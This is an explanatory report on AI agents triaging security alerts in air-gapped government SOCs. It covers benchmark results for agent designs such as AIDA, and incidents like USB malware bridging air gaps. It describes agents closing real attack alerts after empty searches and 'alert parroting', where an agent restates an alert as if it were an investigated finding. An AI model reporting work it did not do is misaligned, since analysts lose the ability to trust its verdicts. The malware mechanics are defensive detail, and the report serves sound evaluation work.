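# AI Agents for Alert Triage in Air-Gapped Government Security Operations Centres: What to Automate and What People Must Decide

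## How security monitoring works on a network with no internet connection

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, together with its tools, that watches an organisation's networks for attacks and responds to them. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet, and data enters it only by controlled transfer, such as on a disk that staff have scanned and carried in by hand. Governments keep some of their most sensitive work on air-gapped networks, which also need a SOC.

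Researchers have published very little about security monitoring from inside classified networks, so most of the numbers about SOC work come from universities and companies with ordinary internet connections. Only some of those numbers apply to an isolated network.

### One alert, from log entry to decision

Computers, firewalls and login servers keep logs, which are records of events such as an account signing in, a program starting or one machine connecting to another. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects the logs in one place and checks them against detection rules, which are written conditions such as "more than twenty failed logins on one account within a minute". When log entries meet a rule's condition, the SIEM raises an alert.

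*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou) traces one such alert from November 2025 at a university SOC where researchers had taken jobs as entry-level analysts. The logs recorded an encrypted connection from a machine on the university's network to an outside server. A rule matched the traffic to a known backdoor, a program that lets an intruder control a computer remotely. The ticket listed two numerical addresses, a time, and the suspected malware's name and domain.

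The ticket alone doesn't show whether the outside server is really malicious or which machine contacted it, so somebody has to find out. On VirusTotal, a website that checks files and addresses against dozens of security products, 17 of 95 products flagged the server's domain name and none flagged its numerical address. The source address on the ticket was not the machine's internal one. Finding the internal address took another search of the logs, which also showed repeated connections to the same server. The record of address assignments then gave the device's name, and the user directory gave its owner. The verdict was that the machine was probably compromised, with advice to isolate it and block the destination. The researchers' AI agent ran these searches, but analysts at the same SOC otherwise do this kind of work by hand, switching from tool to tool.

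SOCs traditionally divide analysts into tiers. First-tier analysts (students, at this university) carry out triage, the first investigation of an alert. They take alerts from the queue, gather context, write up what they found and decide whether to close or escalate each one. Closing an alert means ending work on it as harmless. Escalating it means passing it to a second-tier analyst, who has more experience and wider access to internal systems, for deeper investigation. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a wrong closure can leave an intruder undetected. A wrong escalation only wastes a colleague's time, though too many will overwhelm the second tier.

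Escalating an alert doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it either. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts how new detection software at the American retailer Target detected an intruder's malware in 2013. The company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to Minneapolis, but staff there ignored it, and the attackers stole customers' card data.

### Why most alerts are harmless

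Analysts grow sceptical of alarms because so few of them indicate real threats. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is the estimate of one lead analyst, who told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The team surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Survey answers varied from one respondent who found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated to another who found 50 in 200.

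The interviewees said that most of these false positives are benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what its author wrote it to match, but the activity had a legitimate reason. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. Another rule repeatedly and correctly flagged outdated versions of Java at companies that had many of them.

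In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre's nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although an automatic blocking system handled some of them from 2020. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks, 49% were benign triggers, and at least 27% were real attempts that failed. The network alerts also missed four of the period's eleven successful attacks, so a high volume of alerts does not mean that coverage is good.

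That centre leaves parts of its network open to researchers worldwide, so strangers probe it constantly. Most of those failed attempts should disappear from the queue on an air-gapped network. The benign triggers will stay, because administrators on a classified network still run unusual scripts and old software still matches the rules written to detect it.

Better rules do not solve the problem, because attacks are so rare that even good rules produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a network logs a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. If the rules catch nine of those ten and misfire on one in a thousand harmless events, analysts receive nine real alerts and about a thousand false ones, so less than 1% of the alerts are real.

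Newer data are similar. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded alerts for a week at a company that hosts business software. A single tool monitoring 44 servers with six active rules produced 15,060 alerts. The researchers' simulated attack caused 1,866 of them, and the other 13,200 or so were harmless. The company also ran other security tools, which these figures don't cover.

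Published figures for daily alert volume vary widely. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 a day, with the largest environments near 1,000. Part of the gap probably comes from counting alerts at different stages of processing. The SOC described in *SherAgent* (2026) received thousands of raw alerts each day in December 2025, and hundreds still needed a person after software had filtered them and removed duplicates. A SOC's alert count is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether it was taken before or after filtering.

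Analysts need to know the network to tell a benign trigger from an attack, and secrecy limits what they can learn about it. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that, depending on the classification, analysts may never see diagrams of the network they monitor. Another, at a public-sector body that was slow to buy new technology, had no SIEM and read each tool's logs directly.

### From fixed scripts to AI agents

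SOCs automated parts of triage long before language models existed. The simplest method is a script that runs the same steps every time. For the backdoor alert above, a script might look up the domain name, escalate the alert if more than ten security products flag the domain, and close it otherwise. Seventeen products flagged this domain, so the script would send the alert to the second tier. If the script's author had chosen to look up the numerical address instead, which no product flagged, the script would have closed the alert.

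A SOC can also rank alerts before anyone opens them. Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based alerting, which scores each alert using simple assumptions, such as that an attack is more likely when several different rules fire on one machine within an hour. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Across eight datasets, a combination of five assumptions averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by the rule's severity label and 0.5 for no sorting. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks, so a real SOC should expect to tune the method. The method suits an isolated network because it needs no training data and little computing power. It only sets the order of the queue, so someone still has to investigate the alerts.

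An AI agent is meant to do the investigating. It is a language model that chooses and calls tools, reads the results and decides its next step. The model receives the alert as text and writes a request, such as a SIEM search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text, and the model then writes another request or a final report. At the university SOC, the researchers gave the model written instructions describing the SOC's workflows, and the model planned its searches from those instructions and the results of each search. For the backdoor alert, one search returned the machine's internal address, and the model then requested the assignment records for that address. Tsegai and colleagues also distinguish agents from older automation in this way. Older automation may use plenty of context, but it follows a fixed procedure and does not decide what more to gather when the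 evidence falls short.

An agent is less predictable than a script, which an auditor can read to learn what it will do with any alert. The only way to know how well an agent works is therefore to test it on alerts whose correct answers are known.

Many connected SOCs already use AI tools, but often haphazardly. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools and 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The other users worked with them individually, without consistent checks on the output.

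### Three kinds of isolation

People use "air-gapped" for networks that differ a great deal in size and in what they can reach.

A standalone enclave is a handful of computers or a few racks of servers, often in one locked room. A deployable kit is a similar set of equipment packed in transit cases for a ship or a field headquarters. The machines connect only to each other, so detection rules, reference data and any AI model must already be on the hardware or arrive on physical media. If the second-tier analysts work in another city, either they travel to the site or someone carries the logs to them.

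A classified wide-area network is far bigger. SIPRNet, the US military's network for information classified up to Secret, provides email and websites to bases around the world. It uses the same protocols as the internet, but encryption keeps its traffic separate from public networks. A SOC on SIPRNet can collect logs from distant sites, consult other SOCs and fetch updates that someone has loaded onto internal servers, but it cannot open public websites. Data from less classified networks enters through a cross-domain solution, an approved system that inspects data and moves it between networks of different classification. Because the sites are connected, malware that gets in at one base may spread to others.

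The third arrangement is a cloud region for secret data. A commercial provider builds the region's data centres for classified work, and customers reach them over classified networks. The US military grades cloud services by Impact Level. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, and officials and vendors commonly use "Level 7" for services above that. A SOC can rent storage, computing power and any other services the provider has installed in the region. The SOC cannot reach the provider's public data centres from there, so a service that exists in the commercial cloud may be missing from the region or out of date.

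AI models are arriving in these regions. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, has announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The department said the AI would synthesize data and support military decisions, and did not mention alert triage.

Google sells a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's own premises, fully disconnected. This gives the customer something like a small cloud region inside an enclave. Elastic, which makes SIEM software, advertises AI agents for this version that use a local copy of Google's Gemini models.

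### Why an isolated network still needs watching

An air gap removes an attacker's direct route in from the internet. People still have to carry data across the gap for their work, and malware can travel with the data.

In February 2025, a soldier reported a slow computer at the headquarters of the Middle Army, a regional command of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force based in Itami, near Osaka. A scan found malware from a USB drive. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei's account of internal army documents, reported that six of eight drives carried the malware, which infects a computer as soon as someone plugs the drive in. Staff had connected the drives to more than 50 computers, and nearly half of those handled classified data such as unit movements. Some belonged to classified command-and-control systems, according to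 CyberInsider. The force has acknowledged that the drives went undetected for nearly a year, and the Japanese government responded by surveying USB use in local governments nationwide, according to *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026).

The account of where the infected drives came from has changed. In June, *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks* (Cluley, 2026) summarised Nikkei's version, in which counterfeit drives reached the army during earthquake relief in March 2024. The army's findings came out in September. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reported that a member of the force had brought the drive in outside official procurement, that nobody had scanned it before use, and that investigators could not establish where the member got it. The later, official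 finding is the better guide to the drive's origin. In both versions, the army's rule that staff must scan outside drives failed, and the infection came to light because a computer was slow.

Malware of this sort can also carry secrets out. ESET, a Slovak security company, analysed tools that the espionage group GoldenJackal used against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and reconstructed the route partly by inference. Malware on an internet-connected computer copies itself to any USB drive that someone inserts, probably disguised as a folder. A user then opens the "folder" on the isolated machine, and the malware records details of that machine on the drive. When the drive returns to the connected computer, the malware there sends the details to the attackers, who send back more programs. Those programs run on the isolated machine the next time someone inserts the drive, without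 anyone clicking on anything. ESET found the same group using a newer set of tools against a government organisation in the European Union from May 2022 to March 2024.

All this leaves traces for a SOC to find. One of the embassy tools tries to contact a public web server every 15 minutes to check whether its host is online. On an isolated machine every attempt fails, so logs of outgoing connections would show up to 96 evenly spaced failures a day. But legitimate software that checks for updates leaves much the same pattern. Uetz and colleagues tested five assumptions, including that regular events are probably routine. A queue sorted on that assumption alone would push the spyware's alerts towards the bottom.

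Insiders are the other reason to monitor an isolated network. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, lists them among the ways into such a network, along with removable media, tampered hardware and compromised suppliers. An employee with a valid account already has access, so the air gap doesn't keep them out. Alerts about insiders are also the hardest to judge. An administrator who copies a thousand files to a disk may be making a backup or stealing them, and the log entries can be identical. Insiders can also cause harm by accident, for example by connecting an unchecked drive.

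### What the SOC loses behind the gap

A SOC on a connected network leans on outside services all day, often without noticing. Behind the gap it loses these:

- Online reputation lookups: analysts cannot ask a site such as VirusTotal whether anyone else has seen a file, domain or address.
- Vendor telemetry: the makers of security software cannot compare activity on the network with what they are seeing at their other customers.
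- Hosted models: the SOC cannot send an alert to a commercial AI service over the internet, so any model it uses must run inside the boundary.
- Automatic updates: new detection rules, malware signatures and software fixes wait until someone brings them across by controlled transfer.
- Remote vendor support: an outside engineer cannot log in to repair a broken tool or help during an attack.

A standalone kit on a ship has none of the five. A SOC in a classified cloud region may have hosted models, if the provider has installed them there, and perhaps some support from the provider's cleared staff. Some connected SOCs choose to do without some of the five. Banstola and colleagues could not use commercial AI services because the university SOC's data had to stay on its own network, so they ran an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can copy and run) on local hardware. Their agent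 still consulted VirusTotal over the internet. In an air-gapped SOC, it would have had to assess the backdoor alert without VirusTotal's 17 flags.

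## How an agent investigates an alert, and how it misses attacks

An AI agent doing triage usually doesn't see every alert. Ordinary software closes the plainly harmless ones first, and the agent investigates the rest.

### From alert to report

Elastic has published the procedure that its security team runs on tens of thousands of alerts a month. Each alert goes first to a script of fixed database queries. When the alert involves a network address, the script runs up to 16 queries to find out whether the address belongs to the company. One query looks for a successful, low-risk login from that address in the past 24 hours, and if it finds one, the script closes the alert and records the reason. This step is fast and cheap because it uses no AI model.

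Those queries would be dangerous on an isolated network, where nearly every address belongs to the organisation. A script that closed alerts because the address was internal would also close alerts about a dishonest administrator or an infected workstation. Fixed queries can still help if each describes a narrow pattern, such as one backup account running one program on one server at 2 a.m.

For alerts that remain after the queries, Elastic's script gathers context from more than 20 sources. It looks up the user's job, location and assigned computers, other alerts about the same user or machine in the past 72 hours, and the outcome of similar cases. A first agent reads this context and closes the alert if it has high confidence that the activity is harmless. Otherwise the software opens a case file, and specialist agents for areas such as Windows, macOS and cloud accounts search the logs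 and write down what happened. Their instructions forbid them to judge whether the activity is malicious. A final agent reads the case file and writes the report, with a verdict, a summary, a timeline and recommended actions. It cannot search the logs, so it can use only the evidence already in the file. It can also close the case if it is confident enough.

Elastic says the whole process takes under three minutes, compared with 30 for a person, and can run in an air-gapped environment on a model the customer hosts. These are the vendor's own figures and don't include a miss rate.

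*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a smaller system in which a model received an alert and a short summary of the network logs, then replied with a plan. The plan could include up to four ready-made queries, such as one listing the addresses behind the most alerts, and one query the model wrote itself. The plan also had to include keywords for searching login and system records. Ordinary software checked the plan and ran the searches. The model then summarised the results and, in a separate step, either gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or asked for one more round.

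The searches made a large difference. The researchers took 30 minutes of logs from an attack on a web server, which included 286 failed logins to one account, and 30 quiet minutes from the same server. Four models each investigated both sets 100 times, starting from an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". When the models saw just the alert and the summary, none of them called the attack malicious in any run. With the searches, each model got it right in 81 to 100 of its 100 runs. On the quiet logs, the models wrongly reported an attack in 2 of 400 runs, but GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time, so it would not have closed any of those alerts.

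Two of the four models ran on a single desktop graphics card, and none of the searches went beyond the local logs, which is promising for isolated networks. But every run used the same attack, so even a hundred runs can show only whether a model handles that attack consistently, and not how many others it would recognise.

### Five ways to investigate the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built a harder test, ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a test network into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, which raised alerts about both an attack and everyday activity. The agent starts with only one alert. It can fetch other alerts by rule, machine and time, search events for a user or address, count alerts, look for unusual spikes, and identify which machine an identifier belongs to. Then it must close or escalate the alert. The correct answers stay hidden until scoring.

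All of these tools search data inside the network, so the agents worked without reputation lookups, as they would behind an air gap. But the model, GPT-4.1, ran on OpenAI's servers. It dates from April 2025, so current models are much more capable.

Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 (18%) were attack-related, a far higher share than in a real SOC. Most of these came from the attacker probing a website. Guessing the names of hidden folders caused 126, and scanning the site's WordPress software for weaknesses caused 94. Of the other five, three came from service scanning, which tests which programs on a machine accept connections, and two came from gaining administrator rights. Most of the harmless alerts were successful mail logins and routine network traffic.

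Tsegai and colleagues ran five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning on every alert:

- Direct-Prompt reads the alert, makes up to three tool calls and decides.
- ReAct makes up to five calls and uses each result to choose the next. The agent at the university SOC works this way.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it.
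- Chain-of-Verification investigates, writes checking questions for itself, answers them and revises its decision.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest of the five approaches, missed the fewest attack-related alerts, but it still missed 91 of 225 (40.4%). Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%, although it used more than six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process). Self-Consistency missed 54.2%, but a manager who looked only at workload would have picked it because it sent analysts the smallest share of all alerts, 8.5%.

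The logs usually contained enough to catch the attack. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five approaches. Much therefore depended on which searches an agent ran and how it interpreted the results.

### Why the agents closed attack alerts

Empty searches were a large part of the problem. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that retrieved no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack-related alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

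An empty search result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong hour, mistyped a machine's name or asked for logs that nobody collects. The agents often treated empty results as evidence of safety anyway. This usually led to the right decision because most alerts are harmless. Of the alerts closed by investigations that found no records, 937 were harmless, or about four in five. A SOC that tracked only overall accuracy could easily overlook the fifth that were closed wrongly.

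Some of those alerts may have been harder to judge. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 of the attack-related alerts, and they escalated similar numbers of these, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often found no records. More searching also made it less likely to escalate. It escalated 86.5% of attack-related alerts when none of its searches was empty and 11.9% after two empty searches.

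Newer models search better but still miss evidence. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on reconstructions of real espionage attacks, using generated logs. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attacker's actions that could be established from the logs. GPT-6-Astra reached 80.3% when it had every type of log. The models also left some of the evidence they had retrieved out of their reports, which on average cited enough to support only 25.0% of the actions.

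In one case directly relevant to isolated networks, Wang and colleagues gave an agent all the logs, and it found the record showing that the web server program had created a suspicious file. They then removed the network and application logs but left that record in place. This time the agent queried web-access logs that no longer existed and never found the record, even though it had a list of the available log sources. An agent moved from a connected SOC to an isolated one will find many sources missing, so its tools should report "source unavailable" rather than return an empty result.

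Self-review made decisions worse overall in ALERT-BENCH. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned correct closures into false escalations, while Chain-of-Verification mostly reversed correct escalations, which cut the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted its own notes.

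The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody may check a closure. The number of tool calls before the two decisions differed by at most about a quarter, and four of the five approaches retrieved less before closing. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation. Part of that gap is natural, since finding something suspicious is a reason to escalate, but none of the five designs required a more complete investigation before closing an alert.

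### AIDA: separating the investigator from the judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work among four roles. Three use the same model with different instructions, and the fourth is ordinary software.

- The Strategist plans the investigation and requests up to five searches per round. It must then commit to a verdict and cite its evidence.
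- The Executor runs the searches. It contains no AI model, and it records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed.
- The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for important information that is missing.
- The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence, then decides or orders another round, up to three in all.

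The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, and it can close one only if the evidence shows a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing. All four roles write to a shared ledger in which nobody can overwrite earlier entries, so an analyst can see how the Judge reached its decision.

One alert was for a successful login to a mail server by the user rebecca.blake. The Strategist found seven logins from one internal address in three minutes, decided they looked like the work of a script, and proposed with 95% confidence to escalate the alert. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program produces the same pattern when it reconnects. The Judge agreed and correctly closed the alert.

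The same reasoning would be weaker in an air-gapped SOC. The network has no outside logins, so their absence means little, and an intruder with a stolen password would also log in successfully from an internal address. The agent would need to know whether that address belonged to the user's own computer.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack-related alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five simpler approaches. Only 12 of its 230 escalations were false. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. AIDA also reversed the pattern of tool use, making more calls before closing an alert (4.79 on average) than before escalating one (2.27).

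The debate between the roles doesn't explain the low miss rate. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and each time it stopped a false escalation. It never kept open an attack-related alert that the Strategist wanted to close. Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA with roles removed on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report.

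| Roles deciding the alert | Attacks missed (of 54) | False escalations | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the other two roles mainly prevented some false escalations to analysts. With only 54 attacks, differences of one or two misses could be due to chance. Overall quality showed a statistically clear drop only when the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge.

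The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of the good performance. They state that a missed attack does far more harm than a false escalation, that a search with no results is not evidence of safety, and that for scanning attacks the text of the alert may be the only clue. The experiments removed roles but kept these instructions, so they don't show how much of the effect came from the wording alone. For an isolated SOC with little computing power, one carefully instructed agent is the sensible thing to try first.

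### How far AIDA's result carries

The attacks in the main test were easy to tell apart from ordinary activity, at least in hindsight. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have beaten AIDA, missing 2.2% of the attack-related alerts with no false escalations. Nobody could have written that script without already knowing which alerts were attacks, and on another network faulty software might trigger the same rules constantly. Still, a low miss rate on this sample mostly means that the agent recognised automated probing of a website.

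AIDA did poorly on the other five alerts, missing all three for service scanning and one of the two about administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but these misses matter because an intruder inside an isolated network is likely to do both.

A second scenario was more varied, with password cracking, remote commands and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of its 20 attack-related alerts and raised two false escalations. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once. The search returned only the original alert, and all three roles, relying on the same incomplete evidence, agreed to close it. Both scenarios come from the same family of datasets, and Tsegai and colleagues settled on AIDA's instructions after trying it on 170 other alerts from the first scenario.

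AIDA also has no "uncertain" verdict like the one Eilertsen and colleagues used. After three rounds, the Judge must close or escalate the alert, even if the evidence meets neither the standard for closing nor the standard for escalating. A SOC that copies the design should make escalation the default in that case. It would also have to replace GPT-4.1 with a model it can host. The five open-weight models that Tsegai and colleagues tried ranged from nearly useless to as good as GPT-4.1.

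### Time saved at a university SOC

Unlike these tests, a study by Banstola and colleagues at the University of South Florida measured whether an agent saves analysts time. Their agent runs locally and uses OpenAI's gpt-oss model. Two of the researchers split eight real tickets between them. They worked each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first.

| Order | By hand (min:s) | With the agent (min:s) | Time saved |
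|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 63:34 | 27:45 | 56% |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 41:34 | 39:56 | 4% |
| All 8 tickets | 105:08 | 67:41 | 36% |

Banstola and colleagues put the average time saving at about 40%, but their published times give 36%. The order in which people used the methods mattered more than that discrepancy. A person working a ticket for the second time already knows what the evidence is and where to find it, so the second pass is faster whatever the method. The 56% saving is therefore too high as a measure of the agent's effect, and the 4% saving is too low.

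A fairer comparison uses only the first pass on each ticket, when nobody knew the answer. The four tickets first done by hand took 63 minutes 34 seconds, and the four first done with the agent took 39 minutes 56 seconds, or 37% less. But these were different tickets, and a single difficult one can shift the result. The agent pass on the sixth ticket took nearly 15 minutes because the researcher had to decode a piece of network traffic by hand. Without that ticket, the time saving in the agent-first group rises from 4% to 19%.

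The trial supports a time saving of perhaps a third on routine tickets, for people who built the tool and knew how to use it. It didn't measure how often the agent reached the right verdict. The recorded times include human work because, under its written instructions, the agent drafts some queries and waits for a person to run them.

The agent got at least one ticket wrong at first, partly because an outside lookup misled it. The alert reported a possible database attack that used a command called REVERSE. The agent concluded that the activity was malicious because the rule had matched and VirusTotal had flagged the outside address. An analyst told it to check the actual traffic. The request was for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

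### The backdoor alert without VirusTotal

The best-documented investigation at the university is of a suspected backdoor in November 2025, when a machine on the campus network connected to an outside server. The table shows the investigation twice, first as Banstola and colleagues published it and then without the outside lookup.

| Question | As published | Without VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Did the connection happen? | Network logs show repeated connections | The same logs |
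| Is the server malicious? | 17 of 95 products flag its domain name | The detection rule's label, plus any threat reports the SOC already holds |
| Which machine was it? | Security logs and address-assignment records | The same records |
| Who uses the machine? | The user directory | The same directory, plus the person's job and permissions |
| Is there a legitimate reason? | No search | Asset inventory and change records |
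| What ran on the machine? | No search | The machine's own logs of programs and scheduled tasks |
| Verdict | Probably compromised | Depends on the last two answers |

Only one answer is lost, but the published verdict relied heavily on it. Without it, an agent may just repeat the alert, which already named the malware. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) calls this alert parroting, which means restating what the alert contains as if it were a finding. The researchers work at Amazon and tested the company's own agent on simulated attacks in its cloud. The agent missed only 14 of 475 attacks, but it found between 18% and 42% of the facts that took real investigation, depending on the type of attack, so a correct verdict doesn't show that an agent investigated thoroughly.

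The machine's own logs could be more useful here than VirusTotal. According to AhnLab's *Distribution of Backdoor Malware with Legitimate Signature, Disguised as Steam Cleanup Tool*, this malware poses as a cleanup tool for the game platform Steam and installs itself in a folder called SteamCleaner. It then installs Node.js, a common tool for running scripts, and downloads two malicious scripts. Finally, it creates two scheduled tasks, with names that resemble Windows components, which run the scripts at every start-up and once an hour.

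Suppose the agent searches the machine's logs for the hour before the first suspicious connection. It finds the new folder, Node.js and the two hourly tasks. The asset inventory lists the machine as an ordinary office computer, the user directory shows that its owner works in payroll, and the change records contain no request to install anything. Connection logs show that no other machine contacts the server. These findings are a better reason to escalate than 17 flags on a website, because they show what happened on this computer.

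The same searches could also justify closing a similar alert. They might show that the owner is a software developer with an approved change covering Node.js and an hourly task, and that the server is one the organisation runs for updates. The agent should check that the details of the change match the alert, including the machine, dates and task name. A change record that only mentions Node.js somewhere on the network would not be enough.

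If the SOC doesn't collect logs from individual machines, the agent can do neither. Begimher and colleagues saw this when their agent investigated malicious files using only a record of commands sent to the cloud service. It correctly dismissed 47.8% of false alarms of that type, compared with 73.4% across all types. An agent that finds no log of what ran on a machine should escalate and report that the log is missing.

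On an air-gapped machine, this malware's installer would probably stall halfway because it has to download its scripts from the internet. The SOC might see the SteamCleaner folder and some failed connections but no malicious scripts. The agent would then have to judge an unfinished infection, and the analyst would have to work out how the installer got onto the machine.

### What internal records cannot settle

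Some systems already rely mainly on internal records. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) built one, *CORTEX*, in which a first agent sorts the alert by type, others follow procedures for that type, and a last one writes the report. The agents can look up a user's roles, a machine's details and past events. If any of the procedures recommends escalation, the system escalates. In a test on records of real SOC investigations, CORTEX scored 0.78 at identifying alerts that needed action, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. A single agent with the same tools scored 0.66, but took 45 seconds per alert, compared with about two and a half minutes for CORTEX. Wei and colleagues don't report CORTEX's miss rate.

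CORTEX escalates on any warning, but some of its procedures give a warning only under narrow conditions. For commands run in PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, it escalates only if the command is malicious and the user is an administrator. An intruder on an isolated network may well start from an ordinary account, and CORTEX would not escalate malicious commands from that account. In another example, the system took no action when someone added an outside guest to a finance group, because the guest had no administrator rights. User roles can help explain activity, but a SOC shouldn't use them to dismiss a command that the agent has already judged malicious.

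Internal records are also weak evidence about insiders, because they show what a person is allowed to do but not why they did it. A change record may be wrong, or an intruder with an administrator's account may have written it.

Approved software poses a similar problem. Someone could have tampered with a program before it reached the network, even if the inventory lists it and a change record covers its installation. A valid digital signature doesn't rule this out, since the fake Steam cleaner had one.

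Sometimes nothing in the logs distinguishes an attack from harmless activity. Three of AIDA's seven misses were attack-related alerts whose log line was identical to a harmless line elsewhere in the data, except for the time and a process number. Searching the same logs again may not separate such cases. The agent should escalate them and state which fact is missing, so that an analyst can ask the user, call the user's supervisor or examine the machine.

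## Choosing a model and hardware that can run inside the network

An air-gapped SOC can get a model for its agent in four ways. It can use a vendor's model in a classified cloud region, install a vendor's model on an appliance inside the enclave, run an open-weight model on its own servers, or tune a smaller model on its own data. The type of isolation narrows the choice. For example, a ship that loses its link to shore also loses access to any model in a cloud region.

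### What speaks for each option

A cloud region gives a SOC the best chance of using one of the strongest models, because companies such as OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their best ones. The provider also buys and maintains the hardware. But it decides when to add new model versions and remove old ones, so a SOC may lose a model it tested only last month.

An appliance is a set of servers with the vendor's model installed, and it keeps working when outside links fail. The clearest example is Gemini on the disconnected version of Google's cloud. The SOC has to pay for the hardware and carry in every update, and it usually can't examine the model's weights. Before buying, the SOC should run the appliance for several weeks with no outside connection, because a licence check that needs the internet may not fail on the first day.

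An open-weight model gives the agency the most control, because the agency can keep its tested version unchanged for years and no company can withdraw it. But the agency needs engineers who can run the model, and it may have no vendor to call if something goes wrong.

Tuning means training an existing model further on the SOC's alerts and its analysts' verdicts. A small tuned model could learn the network's naming habits and routine jobs, and it would run on cheap hardware. But it would have few attacks to learn from. If 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, as at the Illinois supercomputing centre, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would collect about 365 such alerts in a year, probably from a handful of incidents. The model would also learn from every attack that an analyst closed by mistake. And because a tuned model can reproduce text from its training data, staff would have to treat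 its weights as classified. Tuning makes more sense for a narrow job, such as sorting alerts by type, than for deciding which alerts to close.

### The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies

The United States has the largest public effort to put commercial models on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published on 1 May 2026, lists eight companies that agreed to provide resources for deploying their AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It does not name the models or specify whether any of them can run outside a cloud region.

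The agreements did not mean that all eight companies' models were ready to use. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) said some companies were on contract and others were still settling the details. In *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorisation for classified networks.

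The department wanted several suppliers because it had just had a dispute with its only one, Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude models had been the first on the department's classified networks, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. Anthropic wanted the contract to restrict uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two went to court.

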